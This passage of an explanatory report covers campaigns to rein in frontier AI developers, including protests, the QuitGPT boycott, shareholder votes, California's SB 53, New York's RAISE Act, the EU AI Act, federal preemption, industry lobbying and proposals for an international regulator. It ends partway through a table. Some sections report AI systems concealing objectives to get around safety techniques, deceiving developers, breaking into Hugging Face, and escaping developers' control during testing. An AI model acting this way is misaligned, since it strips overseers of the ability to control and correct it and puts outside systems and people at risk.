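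In January 2026 an interviewer in Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought he would. This was close to what Trazzi had asked for. But Hassabis was answering a journalist months after the protest, and his answer committed him to very little because it depended on everyone else agreeing.

PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on the risk of extinction, held its largest protest in London the next month, with around 300 people. In the same period, a petition against a planned data centre in a small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures, and the project did not go ahead. The neighbours wanted a local authority to refuse one project, while PauseAI wanted several companies and governments to act together.

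More than 100 people protested at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company first sold shares to the public, and police arrested four of them, according to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026). *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (Pak, 2026) reports that several dozen more protested outside the Nasdaq stock exchange in New York, where police arrested four people who had sat down at the entrance. Speakers there talked about pollution, health care and the use of Anthropic's AI in the Iran war.

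The New York organisers also argued that early investors could now sell their shares while teachers' and firefighters' pension funds were left exposed to any losses (Wilkins, 2026, *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO*). The IPO went ahead that day and broke records.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest consumer campaign, QuitGPT, had a narrower target. In late February 2026, OpenAI announced a Pentagon contract hours after the government broke with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reports that some people who left ChatGPT also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political fund.

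The market research firm Sensor Tower found that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose by 295 per cent in a day, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. Downloads fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday. The people who deleted the app could still be a tiny share of all users. If 10,000 people normally delete it each day, for example, a rise of 295 per cent means 39,500 removals.

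Altman soon admitted that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and said the company would amend the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of US citizens. The speed of this reversal and Altman's admission make it much better evidence of public influence than anything that followed the three appeals. However, OpenAI kept the contract, and customers were not its only critics.

The campaign's own figures don't measure how many paying customers left. In March it claimed 2.5 million participants, but Fox 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* explains that this included people who had only pledged to leave or had shared news of the boycott on social media. By June the campaign claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

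The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* estimates that most of those who left ChatGPT used the free version. It quotes the historian Rutger Bregman, an early supporter of QuitGPT, who argued that boycotts succeed when they are narrow and easy, like the 2023 boycott of Bud Light beer. QuitGPT was narrow, and it was easy because a dissatisfied customer could open a rival chatbot in less than a minute.

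Many people who joined the boycott switched to Claude, whose paying subscribers more than doubled in early 2026. The boycott therefore rewarded Anthropic for refusing certain military uses, and other developers may have noticed. But it moved money from one frontier developer to another, so it gave neither a reason to train new models more slowly.

### What a cancellation costs

Suppose a company has 20 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month, for a total of $400 million. It would take 200,000 cancellations to reduce that revenue by 1 per cent. If 700,000 people pledge to leave but only one in ten is a subscriber who cancels, the company loses 70,000 subscriptions, or 0.35 per cent of this revenue. Forty employers that each cancel 5,000 subscriptions at the same price would reduce it by 1 per cent.

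Even a loss of 1 per cent might be hard to notice. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports on a study of card payments by 174 million consumers. It found that the four main providers kept only 20 to 45 per cent of their subscribers for a year. At those rates, the invented company would lose 11 to 16 million of its 20 million subscribers in an ordinary year, or roughly 30,000 to 44,000 a day. The boycott's 200,000 cancellations would equal about five to seven days of normal losses, and some of the boycotters would have left soon anyway.

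Boycotters can also come back easily. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of 237 users, found that people commonly use two or three chatbots. Dana Fisher, a sociologist who studies activism, has said that cancelled subscriptions rarely sway a company unless they reach a critical mass. Live in the Future repeats her remark but argues that QuitGPT did reach it. OpenAI more plausibly responded because the bad publicity arrived all at once, when the company also had to worry about its staff and its reputation with businesses.

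Customers do not always want more caution. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users objected so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back, as *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) recounts. GPT-4o was the model in the Raine family's lawsuit. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

### Shareholders

Shareholders of a listed company can put proposals to a vote at its annual meeting, usually asking the board for a report or a policy. Most of these votes are advisory. Campaigners can use such proposals at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but not at OpenAI, whose shares the public cannot yet buy.

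Shareholder proposals about AI have won little support. At Meta's 2026 meeting, a request for a report on how the company oversees its use of data for AI got 10.2 per cent of the votes (Mr. CorpGov, *Meta AGM Results*). A similar proposal at Alphabet got 12.37 per cent at an earlier meeting (PRI, *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*), and one at IBM got only 2.4 per cent in 2026 (Boardroom Alpha).

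Founder control explains part of this. Mark Zuckerberg has roughly 60 per cent of Meta's votes because his shares carry ten votes each. If he opposed the AI proposal, the 10.2 per cent in favour was about a quarter of the other shareholders' votes, so the proposal would have failed even without his votes. A proposal to give every share one vote got 26.5 per cent, which by the same calculation is about two thirds of the other shareholders' votes, so his votes defeated it.

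The pattern was similar at Alphabet, whose founders also hold shares with ten votes each. All ten shareholder proposals failed in June 2026. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that support for the proposal to give each share one vote would have risen from 31 to 96 per cent without the founders' special shares. Ordinary investors want more power over these companies, but most have not tried to use their existing power on AI issues.

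Some large investors are more demanding. The day before Alphabet's meeting, *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Norway's state fund had joined a push for Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. The investors behind the push managed $1.15 trillion. A company may answer such investors in private even when their proposal is certain to lose, because it wants them to keep buying its shares.

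The shareholder proposal procedure is under threat. In 2026 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator of financial markets, largely stopped ruling on whether companies could leave a proposal off the ballot. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) counted about 789 proposals that year, down from 951. Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none of them reached a vote, according to Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals*. The regulator has since proposed to abolish the federal rule on shareholder proposals. Microsoft has agreed to preserve these rights through 2027 regardless of any rule change (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

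### What Anthropic told investors

According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders gets a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Public investors get one vote per share, but they and all other shareholders together have at most 49.9 per cent.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's board and can remove those directors. Anthropic created the trust to help balance profit against the company's public purpose. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the rules as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

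Campaigners who buy Anthropic shares therefore cannot win a contested vote without the founders' support, and the same is true of a hedge fund that wants the company to spend less on safety. Whether this protects the public depends on the founders' judgement, which outsiders have very little power to correct.

Anthropic also warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that the company may become less able to measure their alignment. Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 still plays down the danger and treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. Investors bought the shares less than four weeks later, so the warning does not seem to have deterred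 many of them.

### What polls and experiments show

Polls show broad support for caution, though the result depends on the question. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80 per cent of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules. In an NBC News poll the same year, Americans split 44 to 42 per cent on whether AI would make people's lives better or worse, but people who expect to benefit from AI can still want it regulated.

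In 2023, the polling firm YouGov found 58 to 61 per cent support for a six-month pause in AI development, depending on the wording. Support was lower, at 51 per cent, in a poll by the research group Rethink Priorities that also offered a neutral answer. The Future of Life Institute's own 2025 poll found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI for now, but that figure combines people who wanted to wait for proof of safety with people who never wanted it built.

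People can oppose AI in a poll without changing what they do. Cyrus Beschloss, who runs a survey company, said that people who call themselves anti-AI are using it anyway (TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026)). Their continued use is a reason to doubt that they would join a boycott, but it is weak evidence of hypocrisy, since people who drive also want safe cars.

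In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British research group, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured their willingness to act. On the group's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants then signed a real petition for regulation. The trial provides little evidence about how long the effect lasts, but its results are consistent with the contrast between PauseAI's march and the Pennsylvania petition.

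Most evidence on protest comes from movements on other issues. In experiments published in 2020, Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found that extreme tactics such as blocking traffic reduced support for a movement, because onlookers identified less with the protesters. But in 2022 Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that a radical group can make a moderate group in the same movement more popular by comparison. A sit-in at Nasdaq could therefore reduce support for its organisers but increase support for a charity that is asking for safety tests.

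### Objections to the campaigns

Some scientists think the campaigners exaggerate. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". After that year's letter, developers trained models far more powerful than GPT-4 without a catastrophe, and a movement that keeps giving urgent warnings will lose credibility if nothing happens. Campaigners answer that a gamble can be reckless even if it succeeds. They can also point out that Hinton and Bengio take the danger seriously, as does Anthropic in its own prospectus.

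Another complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from people whom AI is already harming. At Britain's AI safety summit in 2023, civil society groups including the AI Now Institute, an American research group, issued a statement urging governments to prioritize well-established harms, such as those from automated decisions about welfare and pay. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the complaint in three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. This answers the objection as far as public opinion goes, but the experiments did not examine how legislators spend their limited time.

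The 2026 moratorium call shows one way to reduce the conflict. Its signatories listed fraud, surveillance and lost entry-level jobs alongside the existential threat and proposed the same remedies for all of them. However, this approach makes the list of demands longer and harder for any company to satisfy.

Campaigns that warn a product might end the world can also work as free advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful. In *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development*, Digital Watch accuses Meta and others of using the word "superintelligence" to promote their most ambitious models. When the companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, replied in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that nobody should trust the industry to regulate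 itself, but that people should believe it when it calls its technology dangerous, and should demand strict rules. Campaigners can partly guard against being useful to the companies by asking for things the companies would hate, such as criminal liability for executives.

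## Winning binding law in one jurisdiction

A law can bind a company that has ignored petitions and boycotts. Since no worldwide regime exists, civil society groups have lobbied mostly in a few legislatures, especially those of California, New York and the European Union. They hope that a law passed there will change models used everywhere.

### When a local rule travels

Columbia law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for companies following strict EU rules worldwide, even where local law doesn't require it. This happens with frontier models only if the market is too valuable to leave, separate versions cost more than a single one, and the rule covers how a developer trains, tests and guards its models as well as what it sells locally.

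Suppose a developer earns $4 billion a year in a region that begins to require an outside safety test of every new model. The test costs $50 million, and training a separate model for the region would cost $500 million. The developer will test each model and sell the same one everywhere, so customers outside the region also get a tested model. If the region instead bans a feature that earns $1 billion a year elsewhere, and the developer can switch it off by location for $5 million, only local users will lose the feature.

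Rules about how models are developed tend to have more effect outside the jurisdiction that passes them than rules about product features. If European law makes a company protect a model's weights from theft, people outside Europe benefit too, and anyone in the world can read a safety report that California law requires a company to publish.

Meta withheld a product instead. When it released its Llama 3.2 models in September 2024, the licence for the versions that could interpret images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though they could still download the text-only versions. Meta had blamed Europe's unpredictable regulators, and its main objection was to data protection law, not the AI Act. Because Meta gave the weights away, it lost little revenue by excluding Europeans, and the model it released elsewhere was unchanged.

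Companies find it harder to avoid a law in their home state. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, and California's frontier law applies to whoever trains a model, so a company could not escape it just by blocking Californian customers. A company could move, but it would risk losing researchers who did not want to relocate. California has much less power over a developer in Beijing that publishes its weights online.

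### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, a group founded by young people, sponsored the bill, which in California means they helped to write and promote it. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to maintain the ability to shut them down, to hire outside auditors every year and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

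Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He convened a group of experts, whose report led to Wiener's second bill, SB 53. But SB 53 also covers only very large models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves most of its duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It omits the mandatory audits and the "kill switch", which the lawyers Silberman and Craig (2025) call controversial parts of the 2024 proposals. The companies' opposition therefore seems to have shaped the second bill more than Newsom's stated objection did, although his experts had also recommended transparency.

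Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, together with the Secure AI Project. Labour unions, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it. Legislators narrowed the bill further in its last weeks to reduce opposition (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). They removed independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and stopped cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models. They also made companies' assessments confidential when the models were used only internally. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

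| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | New York's RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Every year | Not required | Not required |
| Ban on releasing a model that is too risky | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
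| Maximum penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, 30 per cent for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services |

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects some whistleblowers as well.

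Members of the public can report a critical safety incident to the same office. An academic or a charity can therefore formally submit evidence without legal standing, but the office is required to review only reports from developers.

SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has the same high threshold as in the law's whistleblower rules. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so SB 53 probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the breach unless it fits the deception category. Legislators had limited several categories to actual harm in the same round of concessions that removed the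 audits.

OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but a month after the breach it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. This would close much of the gap, but it would cost smaller rivals proportionally more. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, said the requirement could create a "moat" around firms like OpenAI, but that the protection might still be necessary.

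### Has anyone enforced SB 53?

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking the law. In February 2026 it said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model highly skilled at hacking, without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

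The second accusation is simpler to check. In May OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which it promised to assign each new model a risk tier for each of four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by mid-September the company had released GPT-5.6 in two stages and then GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied, and pointed to the assessments it had published under an older framework. The Midas Project answered that the older framework does not assess loss of control.

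Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said that companies are free to choose their own rules but then have to follow them. This arrangement let his small group compare two public documents and find an apparent violation by OpenAI. It also gives a company a reason to promise less next time, because a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. The Midas Project cannot take OpenAI to court over its findings, since only the attorney general can enforce the law.

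California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the Hugging Face breach and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored its own policies, admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and withheld details of those incidents from investigators. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer has identified (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

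The first page of Bonta's complaint cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those older laws let a judge order a company to change its conduct, whereas SB 53's main remedy is a fine that a frontier developer could pay out of a few hours' revenue. Four nonprofits had relied on the same two laws four days earlier, but unlike them, Bonta does not have to prove that he lost money. No penalty under SB 53 had been reported by early December.

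### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to change it. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments in March 2026, and the amended law closely resembles California's SB 53, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

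Newsom had described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. New York's experience shows that one state's law can weaken another's as well as encourage it, because Hochul and the industry could point to California whenever the bill's supporters asked for more. New York did keep a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and it gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to write detailed rules. Civil society groups can comment on drafts of those rules, and the department can tighten them without another vote by the legislature.

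CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 with European and voluntary rules. It finds that the strictest bills failed, while those that mirrored what companies already did became law. Many developers had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, so the state laws probably changed the consequences of abandoning those promises more than they changed how companies build models.

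### Attempts to override the states

A federal law can preempt, or displace, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some broadband funding to states whose laws his administration considered onerous. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months later that states were increasingly passing AI laws.

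Pressure can change a state law without a court ruling. xAI and the Justice Department challenged Colorado's broad AI law in court, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any judge had ruled. The lawsuits were not the only cause, since Colorado's governor had doubts about the original law from the beginning. The privacy group EPIC says the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

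Congress does have that authority. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would have preempted state laws for three years, and that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The two representatives' FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. If that version passed, California could not restore the audits it dropped from SB 53.

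In November Trahan instead proposed "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, for example, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state with a 30-day deadline would have to shorten it. Someone would still have to decide which law is more protective when one requires faster reports and the other requires better ones. The full text of the new version had not appeared by the end of November.

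The companies argue for a single rulebook on the grounds that fifty sets of rules cost money and slow adoption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is weak evidence about the effect of frontier laws in particular, because New York has already copied most of California's and only a handful of companies have to comply with either.

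Democrats will control the House from January 2027, so the House is more likely to support a federal floor that states can exceed than a ban on stronger state laws. A good federal floor would be worth more to civil society than another state law like SB 53, because it would also cover states that have done nothing. A weak federal law that overrode state laws would stop groups from making progress in the states, where they have had most success.

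### Making the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and placed no specific duties on general-purpose models. That November, more than 100 civil society organisations, led by digital rights groups such as European Digital Rights and Access Now, published a joint list of changes they wanted. The Future of Life Institute separately pressed legislators to cover general-purpose systems.

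The digital rights groups won several of their demands. The final Act lets people complain to an authority, makes public bodies assess how some systems will affect fundamental rights, and bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The groups lost on policing and security. Police may use live facial recognition in public in some circumstances, and the Act does not apply to national security. The groups also failed to stop companies from deciding for themselves that their systems in sensitive fields are not high-risk.

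The rules for general-purpose models nearly failed late in the negotiations. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding duties for the underlying models with codes of conduct. Mistral, a French developer whose advisers included a former French minister, had lobbied against the duties. Researchers and nonprofits campaigned to keep them, and the European Parliament refused to drop them. The campaign strengthened the Parliament's position, but the release of ChatGPT a year earlier had probably done more to persuade legislators that a law on AI had to cover these models.

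The Act left the details to a code of practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the code between the autumn of 2024 and July 2025 with comments from almost 1,000 participants. Nonprofits and academics could submit written comments and attend working groups. However, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, while other participants had far fewer chances to speak.

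AI safety groups gained more from the code than digital rights groups did. Signatories must assess four dangers in every model of the most advanced class: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They must normally also have independent outsiders evaluate the model, which SB 53 does not require. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights are not on the list, although signatories must consider them when they look for further risks. Companies send their full safety frameworks and model reports to the AI Office but have to publish only summaries, and only in some cases.

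OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta is still bound by the Act and has to show in some other way that it complies.

OpenAI's framework of May 2026 is some of the best evidence that these laws affect companies beyond one region. OpenAI describes it as a public document "focused on specific regulatory obligations", and it covers the same four dangers as the European code. One of the four is manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention, so that category very probably came from Europe. The Midas Project then used the document to accuse OpenAI of breaking Californian law. In this case, a promise with European content became enforceable in California. But OpenAI's missing risk tiers are a reminder that a company can adopt a document without changing how it releases models.

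In November 2025 the Commission proposed loosening the Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A coalition of 127 civil society organisations called the package the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. The amendments that followed postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys. Legislators rejected one proposal that the groups opposed, which would have let companies stop publicly registering systems they had themselves exempted from the high-risk rules. They also banned AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent. The duties of frontier model providers stayed largely the same, so the delay mainly hurt people whom employers, schools and public authorities assess with AI.

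### Industry influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by deciding which problems officials discuss, and 13 described direct advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned influence over academics, often through funding, and nine mentioned control of information. The experts worried most that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others.

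These numbers show how many experts raised each method, not how well it works, and 17 people cannot represent all policymakers. Officials also have good reasons to talk to developers, who know their own models best. But the experts' concerns fit what happened to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which both became law after losing the provisions that would have constrained companies most.

Companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light national rules, started in August 2025 with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

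Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and was running for Congress. Some of its ads attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company that has contracts with the immigration authorities, rather than his views on AI. Spending like this can discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills, even if voters never learn what the dispute is about. The donors also want Congress to override state AI laws, but despite their spending, it had not done so by December 2026.

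American charities cannot match this spending, because tax law forbids them to support or oppose candidates. They may do limited lobbying on bills, and many set up a separate organisation that can do more. Groups that want stricter rules have an awkward ally in Anthropic, which would have to comply with those rules but might gain if they slowed its competitors.

OpenAI used a different kind of pressure in 2025, when it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, were part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit over its restructuring. In August, while the legislature was still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode. Calvin said OpenAI demanded his private messages about the bill with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

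Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that the company wanted to know whether Musk was funding his supporters. He called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Encode said it had received no money from Musk, though he had given millions to another subpoena recipient, the Future of Life Institute, years earlier. Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about funding, but it is much less convincing as a reason to ask for messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with whether OpenAI had broken its promises to Musk. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

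Newsom still signed SB 53 about six weeks after the deputy's visit, but the subpoenas burdened groups with very few staff. Johnston, whose Midas Project also received one, said insurers then refused to cover his organisation.

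## Proposals for a supranational regulator

A supranational body is an institution above individual states. Some people want one for frontier language models because a treaty that the United States and China both joined could set the same limit for developers in both countries, which no national law can do. The proposals range from purely advisory panels to regulators that could inspect data centres and punish violations.

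### Seven functions and their models

*International AI Institutions*, a review of the literature up to about 2023, covers forty-nine proposals for new bodies. People usually describe these bodies by comparing them to an existing institution, but the comparison can leave unclear what the new body would be allowed to do.

| Function | Usual model | What the body does | Would it bind a developer? |
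|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Summarises the evidence for governments | No |
| Standards | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Writes common technical rules | Only after a state puts them into its own law |
| Licensing | Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946 but never created | Decides who may carry out a dangerous activity | Yes, if states enforce its decisions |
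| Inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Checks whether states are keeping their promises | Indirectly, because its government must let inspectors in |
| Emergency response | The IAEA's emergency centre | Spreads warnings and arranges help | At most, it would have to report accidents |
| Joint research | The European physics laboratory CERN | Runs experiments too expensive for one country | No, unless states ban similar research elsewhere |
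| Sanctions | UN Security Council | Imposes penalties on states | Indirectly, through pressure on its government |

Treaties normally bind states, not companies. If the United States joined a treaty that capped the size of training runs, OpenAI would have to obey the cap only if American law gave some authority the power to stop a run. A supranational regulator would therefore need national regulators, or at least national laws, in every country with a frontier developer.

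Aviation is an example of how international standards can influence companies even when states may opt out. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, a state that departs from an ICAO standard only has to notify the organisation. Nearly all states adopt the standards, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) attributes this to other states being able to see who deviates. States can also restrict access to their markets. The US aviation regulator checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to ICAO standards, and if a government fails, its airlines cannot add flights to the United States. Mexico's airlines were under this restriction from 2021 to 2023.

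Robert Trager and colleagues have proposed a similar system for AI. Their organisation would certify countries rather than companies, and its members would put up trade barriers against countries that failed certification and against products containing AI from those countries. National regulators would carry out the inspections, so trade secrets would not have to leave the country. This is probably the most realistic way for an international standard to bind a developer, but it works only if the developer needs the markets it would lose.

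Joint research does not bind anyone by itself. CERN, for example, has no power to stop physicists from working elsewhere. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has supported a "CERN for AI" for the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that such plans depend on banning the same research outside the shared laboratory. They would therefore also need inspectors.

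### What the United Nations has and what Guterres wants

The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussion, but no regulator. When the panel presented its preliminary report in July 2026, it warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's abilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). The panel has less access to evidence than the IPCC, because climate scientists can measure the atmosphere independently, while AI companies hold much of the evidence about their models.

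Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, wrote in August that these UN initiatives could not produce binding rules and that nobody there was discussing a treaty to regulate AI. Secretary-General António Guterres went beyond these initiatives at a summit in Barbados on 23 November, when he urged states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

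The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks. He also wanted to hold AI companies to account the way governments hold the makers of aircraft and medicines to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

A framework of this kind could lead to a regulator, but Guterres did not propose a particular agency, a limit on training or a penalty. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report by the UN's news service carried by allAfrica, describes him as asking states to begin discussions. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet the deadline.

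The Barbados summit also issued a call to action asking governments, companies and foundations to invest more in the AI capacity of the Global South. Participants wanted regional pools of processors that poorer countries could share. Many governments evidently want better access to AI at least as much as they want limits on it, and a regulator that offered only limits would struggle to get their support. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) dealt with a similar problem by promising states help with peaceful nuclear energy if they gave up nuclear weapons.

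### Four proposals compared

Four current proposals cover most of the range. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. China has launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). OpenAI has suggested a body led by the United States, with China as a member. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in November 2025.

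| Proposal | Members | Powers | What triggers action | Enforcement |
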